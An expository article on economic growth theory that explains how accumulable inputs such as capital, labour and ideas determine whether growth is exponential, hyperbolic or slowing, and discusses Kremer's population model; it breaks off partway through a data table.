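# Economic growth when an input can no longer be accumulated

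## Accumulable inputs and the three shapes of growth

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services an economy produces. Its annual rate has changed a great deal over the long run. Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses rough estimates in which world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for more than a century, with no sign of speeding up.

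One family of theories explains both facts in terms of which inputs to production an economy can make more of. An economy that turns extra output into more machines, people and inventions can grow faster as it gets bigger. If one of these inputs stops increasing with output, growth may settle at a steady rate or slow down. Artificial intelligence has revived this question because an economy can use its output to build more AI systems, which might do the work of people.

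### Inputs and returns to scale

Growth theory starts from a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. A common one is

Y = A K^a L^b T^c, with a + b + c = 1.

Y is a year's output, K is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles), L is labour, T is land, and A is technology, the stock of ideas about how to turn capital, labour and land into something useful. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If capital rises by 1% and nothing else changes, output rises by about a%. The exponents are also income shares if each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. Owners of capital then receive a fraction a of all income, workers b and landowners c.

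Suppose that a = 0.3, b = 0.6 and c = 0.1. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. The gain is small because the same workers are spread across more machines. Davidson gives the example of laptops, which stop adding to output once nobody is left to use them. Doubling capital, labour and land together exactly doubles output, since the exponents sum to 1. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Returns are increasing if doubling the inputs more than doubles output, and decreasing if output less than doubles. With a function of this type, returns are increasing if the exponents sum to more than 1 and decreasing if they sum to less.

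Capital also wears out, which economists call depreciation, and the only way to replace it is to set aside some output as investment. The standard equation is

dK/dt = sY − δK,

where dK/dt is the yearly change in capital, s is the fraction of output that people invest and δ the fraction of capital that wears out in a year. Take an economy with output of 100 and capital of 300, which invests 20% of output and loses 5% of its capital a year. It adds 20, loses 15, and ends the year with 305. More capital means more output, which means more investment, so there is a feedback loop here. But if nothing except capital grows, the loop fades. When capital reaches about 452, output has reached only 113, and the 22.6 of yearly investment just covers the 22.6 of wear. Growth stops. Robert Solow established the general result in the 1950s, and Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of another growth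 theorist's work, puts it in similar terms: piling up objects runs into diminishing returns and cannot sustain exponential growth by itself.

### Which inputs are accumulable

Davidson defines an input X as accumulable if dX/dt, the rate at which its stock changes, is an increasing function of output Y. Capital qualifies because its rate of change, sY − δK, increases with Y.

Population is accumulable if higher output, with today's population held fixed, would lead to more people being alive later than otherwise. World population is still growing, but growth alone does not make it accumulable. Where food was scarce, population was accumulable because more output meant more food, which supported more people. In the countries that industrialised first, it has not been accumulable since about 1880, because families there had fewer children as they became richer. An input can therefore become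 accumulable or stop being so without any change in what it contributes to production.

Land cannot be accumulated, except in small amounts by measures such as draining marshes. Oil is even further from being accumulable, because the stock in the ground only shrinks, and an economy that produces more will usually burn it faster. Oil companies can spend money on finding new fields, but this increases the known stock without changing the total in the ground.

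Ideas are harder to classify because output cannot be invested in them directly. They come from people and equipment engaged in research, so output adds to ideas only by adding to research, either by feeding a larger population with more inventors in it or by paying for more laboratories. Ideas are accumulable as long as some link of this kind holds, whatever its strength. How strongly they respond to output depends partly on whether the number of researchers responds too.

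### Why ideas are non-rival

Adding ideas to the list matters because, as the economist Paul Romer explained, they differ from machines in being non-rival. Any number of people can use Pythagoras's theorem at the same time without using it up. A machine is rival, because one factory's use of it rules out another's. Skills are also rival, because a trained engineer can be in only one place at once and training a second engineer costs as much as training the first.

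*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the example of a firm that makes hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, and with one factory and 100 workers it then makes 100,000 drives a year. To double production, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. Romer then supposes that the firm also doubles the design work, to 20,000 hours, and that this yields a 30-megabyte drive the same factories can make. Doubling every input now triples the firm's output of storage, because it makes twice as many drives and each holds 50% more.

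Copying the factories and workers in this example already doubles output, so any improvement in the design takes the total past double. This is true even though doubling the engineering hours did not double the quality of the design. Objects and ideas taken together therefore have increasing returns, as long as more knowledge is of some use.

Technology, A, has an exponent of 1 in the production function because it is measured so that doubling it doubles the output of the same machines, workers and land. (The function doesn't specify how much research it takes to double A.) Doubling A along with capital, labour and land therefore quadruples output. Nobody can double land, however. Romer points out that this doesn't damage the replication argument, which concerns what would happen if all the rival inputs did double. It does matter for an actual economy. With land fixed and the exponents above,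 doubling workers and machines multiplies output by 2^0.9, or about 1.87. Technology only has to improve by 7% for output to double, and if technology doubles as well, output rises by a factor of 3.7.

### One equation

An economy with several inputs, each feeding the others, is complicated to solve. The shapes its growth can take are easier to see in an equation with a single variable, in which output governs its own growth:

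dY/dt = k Y^(1+ε).

Here k is a positive constant that combines factors such as the saving rate. The equation is less simplistic than it looks, because it is mathematically a special case of the models economists already teach, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. That paper fits an equation of this type to twelve thousand years of world output.

Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate, g = kY^ε. If ε (epsilon) is positive, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms. If ε is zero, size makes no difference, and if ε is negative a larger economy grows more slowly. To find the path over time, differentiate g, which gives dg/dt = εg². An equivalent statement is that the reciprocal, 1/g, falls by ε every year. So if growth starts at g0,

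g = g0 / (1 − εg0t).

If growth starts at 3% a year, its reciprocal, 1/g, starts at 33.3. With ε = 0.5, the reciprocal falls by 0.5 a year and reaches zero after 67 years, when the growth rate and output both become infinite. In general, this takes 1/(εg0) years for positive ε, where g0 is the initial growth rate. With ε = −0.5, the reciprocal rises by 0.5 a year and doubles over the same 67 years, so the growth rate halves.

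| Years from start | ε = −0.5: growth rate, output | ε = 0: growth rate, output | ε = 0.5: growth rate, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3%, ×1 | 3%, ×1 | 3%, ×1 |
| 20 | 2.3%, ×1.7 | 3%, ×1.8 | 4.3%, ×2.0 |
| 40 | 1.9%, ×2.6 | 3%, ×3.3 | 7.5%, ×6.3 |
| 60 | 1.6%, ×3.6 | 3%, ×6.0 | 30%, ×100 |
| 67 | 1.5%, ×4 | 3%, ×7.4 | infinite |

After twenty years an observer with imperfect statistics would have trouble telling the three economies apart. After sixty the difference is enormous.

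Growth is superexponential if its percentage rate rises over time, and hyperbolic if it also reaches infinity at a finite date. With ε = 0.5, the first doubling takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8. Each doubling time is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years, at which point output becomes infinite. With ε = 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 23 years. With ε = −0.5, the first three doublings take 28, 39 and 55 years.

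That last case is subexponential growth, which people often mistake for stagnation. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) object to this in *When economic growth is less than exponential*. They study paths on which the growth rate falls at a percentage rate proportional to its own level, which is the equation above with ε at or below zero (their "damping coefficient" is −ε). At ε = −1, output rises by the same absolute amount every year. Below −1, the yearly increments shrink, but output still eventually passes any given level. The economy stands still only in the limit, as ε goes to minus infinity. In the ε = −0.5 economy, after a thousand years growth is down to 0.2% a year and output has risen 256-fold. Groth and colleagues also fitted their formula to post-war output per person in a sample of rich countries and found damping coefficients between 0.17 for the United Kingdom and 1.43 for Germany,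 which started from a growth rate of 12.4% in 1951. They do not claim that the formula describes these countries better than a gradual settling towards exponential growth would, and Germany's figure probably reflects post-war rebuilding more than any permanent value of ε.

### What a blow-up means

No economy will produce an infinite amount of anything, so when an equation reaches infinity at a finite date (a finite-time singularity), we should assume it stops describing the economy before then. In the ε = 0.5 example, output one month before the singularity would be 640,000 times its starting level and would have to double again in nine days. Long before that, some cost or delay that the equation leaves out, such as the time it takes to build a factory, would have slowed growth.

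In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday. Population fell behind the curve from about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The economist Javier Birchenall finds no fault with the mathematics, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, but thinks the郎 error was treating a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law.

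Economists disagree about how much a singularity counts against a model. Groth and colleagues, following Solow, think positive values of ε are relevant only to passing phases, because they lead to a singularity. Davidson replies that every model applies within bounds, and that one that fails near infinity may be informative well before it. The best fit for world output in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay, reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman also declines to reject the model for that reason. He finds that the infinities go away once the model includes natural resources that economic activity can affect, though a collapse can replace them.

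These positions are closer than they sound, since no one in the debate expects output to follow the curve all the way to infinity. The singularity doesn't tell us when the economy will leave the curve. If the ε = 0.5 economy leaves in year 40, growth peaks at 7.5% and the episode looks like a long boom. If it leaves in year 60, output has already risen a hundredfold. Both cases are consistent with infinite output being impossible, so anyone arguing for the early exit has to identify what would cause it.

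### High growth and rising growth

Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean growth of world output above 30% a year. This definition concerns the speed of growth, while ε describes whether that speed changes, so growth can be fast without accelerating, or accelerate while still slow. In the simplest model that Jones describes, output is proportional to capital, Y = AK, with A constant, and the growth rate is sA − δ. An economy that invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year and gets 1.75 units of yearly output from each unit of capital grows at 30% a year forever. This reaches Davidson's threshold, but the growth is exponential, with ε = 0. World growth was superexponential as it rose from 0.03% to 0.3% a year over several thousand years, but the change was too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

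Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the other. China's output grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, much of it by catching up with technology that existed elsewhere, but that average doesn't show whether growth rises with the size of an economy. A forecast of 30% growth doesn't imply a singularity either. Davidson notes that in some models the growth rate rises without limit but never becomes infinite, a possibility the single-variable equation leaves out.

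The equation also takes ε as given, although the shape of the path depends on it. An economy's inputs include machines, workers, ideas and land, and only some of these respond to output. What determines ε in such an economy, and how does it change when an input stops responding to output?

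## How losing an input changes returns to scale

The value of ε depends on a loop in which output pays for inputs and the inputs then produce more output. To measure the strength of the loop, take the production function Y = A K^a L^b T^c and turn it into growth rates. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, each weighted by its exponent, so

g_Y = g_A + a g_K + b g_L,

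where g_Y is the percentage growth rate of output, g_A that of technology, and so on. Land would add a fourth term, but the amount of land doesn't grow.

### The threshold

Suppose capital, labour and research each receive a constant share of output. For this economy to grow at a constant rate g, capital would also have to grow at g, because its growth rate, sY/K − δ, is constant only if the ratio of output to capital is constant. The same is true of labour if population responds to output. Roodman's model gives population the same kind of equation as capital, with an investment rate and a rate of loss.

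Ideas need a different equation, because they tend to get harder to find as technology advances. A common form is

g_A = θ R^λ A^(−β),

where R is research input, θ (theta) is a constant, λ (lambda) measures how much faster technology improves when more research goes on at once, and β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, for example, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that a given research effort produces. For technology to grow at a constant rate, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. This means that λg_R = βg_A, so technology grows at r times the rate of research input, where r = λ/β. The ratio r measures research returns. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take it to be about 0.32, from a study of the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

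If research spending is a constant share of output, technology grows at rg. Putting the three growth rates into the first equation gives

g = rg + ag + bg = (a + b + r)g.

A constant positive growth rate is possible only if a + b + r is exactly 1. If the sum is larger, growth of 1% brings in enough capital, labour and technology for more than another 1%, and growth speeds up. If it is smaller, growth slows down. The condition for superexponential growth is therefore

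a + b + r > 1.

With a = 0.3, b = 0.6 and c = 0.1 as before, and r = 0.32, the sum a + b + r is 1.22. If a windfall doubles this economy's output for long enough that its inputs adjust, capital, labour and research all double, and technology rises by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25. When the windfall ends, the economy can produce 2^1.22, or 2.33, times its original output, which is more than the doubling that started the process.

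Since a + b + c = 1, the condition is equivalent to r > c. Land is the only input this economy can't get more of, so growth speeds up if improving technology more than makes up for the fixed supply of land. Here r is 0.32 and c is 0.1, so the condition is easily met.

### How fast growth speeds up

The threshold gives the sign of ε but not its size. To find the size, treat capital and labour as a single bundle F whose contents grow in proportion, so that Y is proportional to A F^d, with d = a + b, and ignore depreciation. Then look for a path on which all growth rates are proportional to Y^ε. The bundle grows at a rate proportional to Y/F, so F must be proportional to Y^(1−ε). Technology grows at a rate proportional to Y^λ A^(−β), so A must be proportional to Y^((λ−ε)/β). Substituting both into the production function and matching the powers of Y gives

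1 = (λ − ε)/β + d(1 − ε), and therefore ε = (d + r − 1)/(d + 1/β).

With λ = 1, an r of 0.32 means that β is about 3.1 and ε is 0.18. An economy that starts at 3% growth would then reach infinite output after about 185 years, compared with 67 years when ε was 0.5. If λ and β were both half as large, r and the threshold would be the same, but ε would be 0.14 and the economy would reach infinite output after 233 years. So r is enough to tell whether growth accelerates, but the time to infinite output also depends on the sizes of λ and β.

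Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote their review at the research organisation Epoch AI, reach the same exponent by a different route. They begin with an economy that can buy all its inputs with output, and in which multiplying every input by x multiplies output by x^d. If investment keeps the inputs in fixed proportions, then dY/dt is proportional to Y^(2−1/d), which is hyperbolic whenever d is above 1. (With λ = 1, the formula for ε above is this same result with d + r in place of d.)

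Erdil and Besiroglu then let ideas get harder to find. In an economy where technology multiplies everything else, machines can grow faster than ideas and still be useful, so growth accelerates if d + r > 1. With r at 0.32, d only has to exceed 0.68. Their initial condition is far too strict for such an economy because it assumes technology has to grow in fixed proportion to machines and workers, so the input with the worst returns limits growth. Under that assumption, acceleration would need r above 0.5 even with constant returns to the physical inputs. Their investment rule isn't the best possible one, but if a mediocre rule produces hyperbolic growth, a better one should too, barring severe market failures.

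Davidson lists growth conditions for several published models, and these conditions look different mainly because the models use different symbols. In a simplified version of Roodman's model, the condition is α + β > −φ/(1 − φ), where α and β are the exponents of capital and labour, and φ is the exponent of existing technology in the equation for new technology. Research returns are r = 1/(1 − φ), so the right-hand side equals 1 − r, and the inequality is again a + b + r > 1. Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population and technology has no capital, so its condition is b + r > 1. A 2001 model by Jones, who reviewed Romer's work, gives the same condition as Kremer's once technology has an exponent of 1.

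Kremer's version has a smaller margin. Based on sharecropping contracts, he took one third as a high estimate of land's share of output. With b = 0.67 and r = 0.32, the sum is 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. Depreciation also matters when output is low. An economy that can't replace what wears out will shrink even if its sum is above 1, and Davidson's conditions are for economies that are already growing.

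All of these versions assume constant exponents. A 1% increase in capital adds 0.3% to output whether machines are scarce or plentiful, which means that the elasticity of substitution (σ, a measure of how easily one input replaces another) is exactly 1. With σ below 1, a scarce input limits output more as the others accumulate, so even if the exponents initially sum to 1.22, that sum could fall. The fixed-proportions case, where r had to exceed 0.5, is the extreme version. Davidson regards σ = 1 as a suspiciously exact value too, but accepts it as a working assumption because it has empirical support.

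### When labour stops responding to output

Now suppose people stop having more children when output rises, and nothing else changes. Workers are as productive as before, and b is still 0.6. But higher output no longer leads to more workers, so b drops out of the sum.

If output can buy research directly, as in the derivation, technology still responds to output and the sum is a + r = 0.62. If people do the research, and a constant fraction of the population works in it, research input grows only as fast as the population. Technology then doesn't respond to output either, so r is zero and the sum falls to capital's 0.3.

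| Inputs that respond to output | Sum | What the inputs can sustain after a windfall doubles output |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, labour and technology | 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.32 = 1.22 | 2.33 times the original output |
| Capital and technology (purchased research) | 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62 | 1.54 times |
| Capital only (human researchers) | 0.3 | 1.23 times |

If researchers are human, an economy that can no longer accumulate labour loses both the 0.6 that extra workers would have added by making goods and the 0.32 that extra researchers would have added by improving technology. The second loss is easy to overlook because, as long as population followed output, the number of researchers did too, and the sum was 1.22 whether the research input was money or people.

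The assumption that research can be bought with output is stranger than it sounds, because research spending mostly pays wages, and wages rise as the economy gets more productive. An economy that spends 3% of its output on researchers' salaries will employ roughly the same fraction of its workforce in research however rich it gets. Higher output buys more research only if it can be spent on something other than people, such as equipment.

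In a more realistic version, researchers and equipment would work together. Davidson adapts such a model from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If capital has an exponent of κ (kappa) in research, and λ = 1, the condition without accumulable labour becomes a + κr > 1. Davidson sets capital's exponent at 0.4 in both production and research, and r at one third, which makes the sum 0.53. In the example here, with 0.3 for both exponents, the sum is 0.40, which is much closer to the human-researcher case than to purchased research.

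The value r = 0.32 is for human researchers, not purchased research, because Bloom and colleagues estimated it with labour as the only research input. Roodman reran their data with output as the research input and got a figure that translates to r = 0.25. With that value, the sums for purchased research would be 1.15 before the loss and 0.55 after it, so the first would still be above 1 and the second still below.

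The conclusion holds even with much larger errors in r. If labour can be accumulated, growth accelerates for any r above 0.1. If it can't, growth accelerates with purchased research only if r is above 0.7. With human researchers, no value of r is high enough, because a alone has to exceed 1. Davidson makes a similar argument to show that growth stopped accelerating mainly because of the loss of labour as an accumulable input, rather than because ideas became harder to find.

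One exception is Roodman's model, which implies r = 1.25 when fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE. That value would keep growth accelerating even without labour. Davidson doubts that it applies today, since growth has not accelerated over the last 120 years, and suspects that it includes one-off gains such as better institutions for research and business. Using only data from the year 1000 onwards lowers r to 0.43. This seems a fair reason to set the higher figure aside, although it uses the recent slowdown, which the theory was supposed to explain, as evidence about r.

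### Growth at the pace of population

A sum below 1 doesn't mean that growth has to stop. The labour force may go on growing for reasons that have nothing to do with output. If it grows at an outside rate n, labour contributes bn to growth each year regardless of what happens elsewhere in the economy. With purchased research, steady growth has to satisfy

g = ag + rg + bn, and therefore g = bn/(1 − a − r).

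With the example's numbers, this is 0.6n/0.38, or 1.58n. With human researchers, technology grows at rn, so

g = ag + rn + bn, and therefore g = (r + b)n/(1 − a),

which is 0.92n/0.7, or 1.31n. If the labour force grows at 1% a year, output grows at 1.58% or 1.31%, and output per person at 0.58% or 0.31%. (Rich countries have grown faster than this, partly because the number of researchers rose much faster than the population.)

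Long-run growth now depends on how fast the input that the economy no longer controls grows. Capital and technology still respond to output, but too weakly to keep each other growing, so they only amplify growth that comes from outside. With purchased research, labour growth of n adds 0.6n to output growth directly. The extra output pays for capital and research that add 0.62 times as much again, then 0.62 times that, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.62), or 2.63, times the original 0.6n, so halving n also halves long-run growth.

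Neither formula includes the investment rate or the share of output or people that goes into research. An economy that invests more will grow faster for a while and end up richer than it would have been, but its growth rate eventually falls back to the same multiple of n. Economists call models like this semi-endogenous because the economy generates its own technology but needs a growing number of researchers to maintain its growth rate. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) point out that it is hard to think of any other input that people can't produce but that could keep growing permanently.

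Subtracting n from either formula gives growth per person:

(r − c)n/(1 − a − r) with purchased research, and (r − c)n/(1 − a) with human researchers.

Both contain r − c, which is 0.22. This is the amount by which the original sum exceeded 1. When population responded to output, this surplus made growth accelerate. Now it only determines whether a growing population makes people richer. If r were smaller than c, more people would still produce more output, but the extra ideas would not make up for having less land per person.

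Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar formula to explain why no economy has sustained very fast growth over long periods. Human biology limits n to a few percent a year, so it also limits g. They take r = 1 from surveys of the research literature, with 0.3 for capital, 0.7 for labour and no land, and put growth at about 1.5n. Their equations give about 2.4n for total output, though, and 1.5n is closer to growth per person. The argument doesn't depend on which figure is right, because both are modest multiples of n. The contrast with 1.31n shows how much the multiple depends on r.

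### The knife-edge

With n = 0, both formulas give zero long-run growth unless the sum is exactly 1, in which case the economy can grow exponentially without an external source of growth. Economists call a result that holds only for one exact value of a parameter a knife-edge condition.

The best-known example is the AK model, where output is proportional to capital. One justification, from Marvin Frankel, is that firms learn from using new machines and other firms copy what they learn. If capital's direct exponent is 0.3, this learning has to add exactly 0.7. With slightly less, growth eventually fades, and with slightly more, it rises without limit. Solow wrote in 1994 that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck. Davidson points out another oddity in Frankel's version. It avoids increasing returns to capital and labour together by making output independent of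 the number of workers.

Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model has weaker learning effects and does not need a parameter to take an exact value. But growth per person is again proportional to the labour force's growth rate, n, and stops when the labour force stops growing.

Robert Lucas's 1988 model relies on skills instead of machines. People spend part of their time learning, and the more they know, the faster they learn. For growth to be exponential, someone who knows twice as much has to learn exactly twice as fast. Davidson asks why it shouldn't be 1.9 or 2.1 times as fast, and adds that people's skills can't grow exponentially forever because their minds and lifespans are finite. Taking "skills" to mean humanity's collective knowledge removes that limit, but then the model implausibly makes progress depend on the fraction of people who are scientists rather than the number.

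In Romer's 1990 model, β is exactly 0, so ideas get neither harder nor easier to find. A constant number of researchers then produces constant percentage growth in technology. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, which raises β, but earlier discoveries also help them make new ones, which lowers it. There is no obvious reason for these effects to cancel out, and if they did, a growing number of researchers would make growth accelerate.

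A sum that is only close to 1 makes surprisingly little difference over a century. Using the formula for ε with λ = 1, an economy that starts at 2% growth would be growing at 2.2% a hundred years later if the sum is 1.05, and at 1.8% if it is 0.95. Growth data are so noisy that either would pass for exponential growth, so a hundred years of steady growth doesn't require the sum to be exactly 1. It does require some reason for the sum to be near 1, and in the example the sum is at most 0.62. Steady growth in the past would also be a poor guide to the distant future, because the two economies eventually diverge widely as growth keeps rising in one and falling in the other.

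A theorem that Jakub Growiec published in 2007 shows that steady exponential growth always requires some knife-edge condition, and that adding more complicated equations doesn't remove this requirement. Growiec (2010) traces the requirement to the assumption of exponential growth itself, and extends the result to other regular patterns of growth. Semi-endogenous models also depend on a knife-edge condition, because they need the labour force to grow exponentially, so the number of people added each year has to be exactly proportional to the number already there.

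But some knife-edges are much easier to believe than others. Jones defends this one on biological grounds, since people reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Constant returns to capital, labour and land are also a knife-edge, strictly speaking, but the argument about copying a factory gives a good reason to expect them. According to the theorem, even a thermostat has a knife-edge, although its temperature settles reliably at the chosen value. Its equation is fragile only if somebody adds a term without a reason to. Davidson concludes that each condition needs judging on its merits, and reports that Growiec agrees.

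Semi-endogenous models also assume that β is constant, but a small error in that assumption has a limited effect. If β drifts between, say, 0.5 and 4, steady growth becomes a somewhat different multiple of n, but it doesn't go to zero or infinity. In the AK, Lucas and Romer models, any lasting error in the crucial exponent, however small, eventually makes growth go to zero or infinity.

### Can competition between firms keep growth steady?

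Some economists have looked for a mechanism to hold an economy at the knife-edge. Oded Galor and David Weil proposed one in 2000 that works through population. Faster growth leads parents to have fewer children and educate them more. That means fewer future researchers and so slower growth, which has the opposite effect on parents. This feedback stabilises growth without requiring an implausible coincidence. Davidson accepts the logic but doubts the prediction, because the UN forecasts that fertility will fall throughout the century.

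In another group of models, the number of products plays this role. The forum post *second wave endogenous growth models and automation* calls them "second-wave" models. As the population grows, firms introduce more products, so the number of researchers working on each product stays the same and growth doesn't accelerate. Early versions needed two exact conditions instead of one. The number of products had to rise in proportion to population, and Romer's β had to be zero for progress on each product.

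Peretto (2018), in *Robust endogenous growth*, tries to derive the same result from the decisions of profit-seeking firms. The model has N firms with an average technology level Z. Returns to Z are increasing, so if N were fixed and firms invested a constant share of output in improving Z, output would reach infinity in finite time. But investors can also start new firms, which raises output in the short run and spreads later research over more firms, slowing the growth of Z. In equilibrium the two effects balance and growth is constant. Peretto claims that this happens for a "thick set of parameter values", not just one exact value.

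Davidson studied the model and couldn't find a fully satisfactory reason why N should grow at just the right speed. He suspects that the knife-edge is in the fixed cost each firm has to pay before it can produce anything, which the model makes proportional to Z. In private correspondence, Peretto confirmed that growth would not be exponential if the cost were proportional to Z^0.9, and thought the same was probably true for Z^1.1. Growiec also found it plausible that the knife-edge is there, though nobody had worked through the mathematics.

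Even if Davidson is right about the location, the condition may still be reasonable. If fixed costs did not keep pace with technology, they would eventually become either a negligible part of firms' costs or nearly all of them, and neither seems likely. Davidson's other objections are harder to answer. If the government banned new products in Peretto's model, and firms kept investing a constant share of output in technology, growth would explode. It is hard to believe that only the creation of new companies keeps output from becoming infinite. The model also requires markets to keep fragmenting, but a few firms dominate search engines, chip production and meat packing.

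A newer version, *Super-robust endogenous growth* (Massari and Peretto, 2026), allows returns to firms' knowledge to be increasing, constant or decreasing across the economy. If they are increasing, research makes firms more profitable, which attracts new firms and shrinks each one's share of the market. The return on research inside each firm ends up constant. Massari and Peretto also estimate the model on a panel of countries since the industrial revolution and find evidence of increasing returns. They infer this from how the speed at which countries approach steady growth varies with their distance from it. This inference assumes that the model's account of firm entry is correct, so the estimate can't establish by itself that new firms keep growth from accelerating.

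The wider evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Bond-Smith (2019), in *The Decades-Long Dispute over Scale Effects in the Theory of Economic Growth*, reads it as favouring models in which growth sustains itself and doesn't depend on population size. Erdil and Besiroglu cite studies that favour semi-endogenous models, and Davidson finds that attempts to tell the two kinds of model apart often give conflicting results. In 2021, he estimated a roughly 25% chance that income per person in the richest countries would keep growing at about 2% a year until 2100, even if population growth slows.

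## Hyperbolic growth when population followed output

For most of history, higher output led to more people, so labour belonged in the sum along with capital and technology. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) builds a simple model of such an economy and tests it on population estimates going back a million years.

### Kremer's model

Output in this model comes from people, land and technology. In the notation used so far, Y = A L^b T^c, with b + c = 1 and everybody counted as a worker. Land is fixed, so T can be set to 1. Income per person is then

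Y/L = A L^(−c).

Better technology raises income per person. A larger population lowers it, because each person has less land to work.

Kremer takes his next assumption from Thomas Malthus. There is some level of income, m, at which population stays constant. Above it population grows, and below it population shrinks. This level is often called subsistence, though it can be higher than bare survival if people marry late or want few children. Kremer first assumes that population adjusts at once, so that income is always m. This gives

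L = (A/m)^(1/c).

If c is one third, doubling technology allows eight times as many people to live at the same income. In terms of growth rates, g_L = g_A/c. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this link by comparing pre-industrial countries. Those with better land or technology had denser populations, but not detectably higher incomes.

The last assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, which everyone can use, so g_A = θL. Combining the two growth equations gives

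g_L = (θ/c) L.

The growth rate of population is proportional to its size. Output is m times population, so it follows the single-variable equation from the first section with ε = 1. The time left until population becomes infinite is 1 divided by its current growth rate. A population growing at 1% a year would become infinite in 100 years, and one growing at 2% in 50.

China and India had huge populations for centuries without inventing most of the world's technology, which seems to contradict the model. Kremer answers that poor people may be less likely to invent. If a change in customs raised population while technology stayed the same, everybody would be poorer, which could reduce total invention. With c at one third, total invention would fall only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. Over the long run this problem disappears, because better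 technology makes population grow while income per person stays at m. Ideas also cross borders, so the equation applies to the whole world or to any isolated region, not to each country separately.

Population can't keep adjusting instantly forever, because the model requires it to grow ever faster and people can only have so many children. In Kremer's fuller version, population adjusts at a limited speed, so it gradually falls behind technology and income per person slowly rises. Eventually, as parents get richer, they have fewer children.

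### How much land the model can bear

Kremer also considers the case where ideas get harder to find. With the ideas equation g_A = θ L^λ A^(−β), and with A = mL^c from the population equation, population growth becomes

g_L = (θ m^(−β)/c) L^(λ − cβ).

So ε = λ − cβ. A 1% larger population does more research, which raises the growth rate of technology by λ%. But supporting that population requires c% better technology, which makes new ideas cβ% harder to find. Growth accelerates if the first effect is larger, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds c. This is the same threshold as in the economy with capital.

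With r at 0.32, acceleration therefore fails once land's share of output reaches 0.32. Kremer's sharecropping figure of one third is just over this limit, but he uses 0.1 for land when he adds capital to the model. Part of the gap between the two figures may arise because some of a landlord's share of the crop pays for drainage or buildings, which are capital.

The choice between them matters a great deal. In Kremer's data, population rose about 750-fold between 10,000 BC and 1960, and its growth rate rose more than 400-fold. Take λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the values behind r = 0.32. If land's share was 0.1, ε is 0.69, and a 750-fold rise in population would make growth about 100 times faster. If land's share was 0.3, the threshold is still met, but ε is only 0.07 and growth would have become 1.6 times faster. That is acceleration in a technical sense, but nothing like what happened. (These values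 of ε are higher than the 0.18 calculated earlier for a land share of 0.1, because population here adjusts at once instead of building up gradually.)

The value of r is the less well supported of the two. It comes from American data for 1930 to 2015, a period of organised research, and no comparable count of researchers exists for the centuries when farmers and craftsmen made most improvements. An estimate of r for those centuries has to be inferred from growth itself, so it can't be independent evidence about why growth sped up.

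Kremer makes one such estimate by assuming that ε was 1 before the modern period and that technology now grows at 2% a year and population at 1%, which implies r = 2. With c at one third, this gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. But the calculation treats the whole population as the research input. The number of researchers has grown much faster than 1% a year, so r is almost certainly below 2.

Kremer also rules out an explanation that leaves people out. If λ is zero, technology's growth depends only on its own level. Population growth could still have been proportional to population if β was about −3, so that each doubling of technology made its growth rate eight times higher. But technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without its growth rate rising eightfold. β could have been −3 until recently and then changed, but Kremer finds it simpler to suppose that research has always needed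 people.

### What the population figures show

Heinz von Foerster and his two co-authors had found the same curve in 1960 without any economic model. They pointed out that exponential growth requires no contact between people. If two separate groups each grow at 1%, so does their total. When people copy each other's inventions, growth can also depend on the size of the whole group. They fitted their curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates. As Roodman suspects, they had probably chosen the date of 13 November 2026 beforehand by some less formal method.

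Their value of ε was very close to 1, so the growth rate on their curve is roughly 1 divided by the number of years left. In 1968, with 58 years left, the curve implied growth of 1.7%. Roodman puts actual growth that year at 2.1%, its all-time peak, so population was growing faster than in a forecast that had been considered absurd. Population fell behind the curve in 1993, when the implied growth rate was about 3%. By 2020 actual growth was half its peak.

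To test the relationship, Kremer regressed population growth on population over 37 intervals between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03. The estimated growth rate at zero population was close to zero, as the simple model requires. If technology had improved at a steady rate unrelated to population, the coefficient on population would be zero and the growth rate at zero population would be positive. Using only data after 200 BC, or giving more weight to longer intervals, hardly changed the result. When Kremer estimated ε, he got values between 0.91 and 1.43, and warned that they fit the data almost equally well.

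Grouping his figures into longer periods shows where the good fit comes from. The last column gives the growth per billion people at which the simple model would go from one period's population to the next. If the model were exactly right, this value would be constant.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Average growth a year | Percentage points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 0.004% | 1.0 |
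| 5000–1000 BC | 5 | 0.06% | 4.5 |
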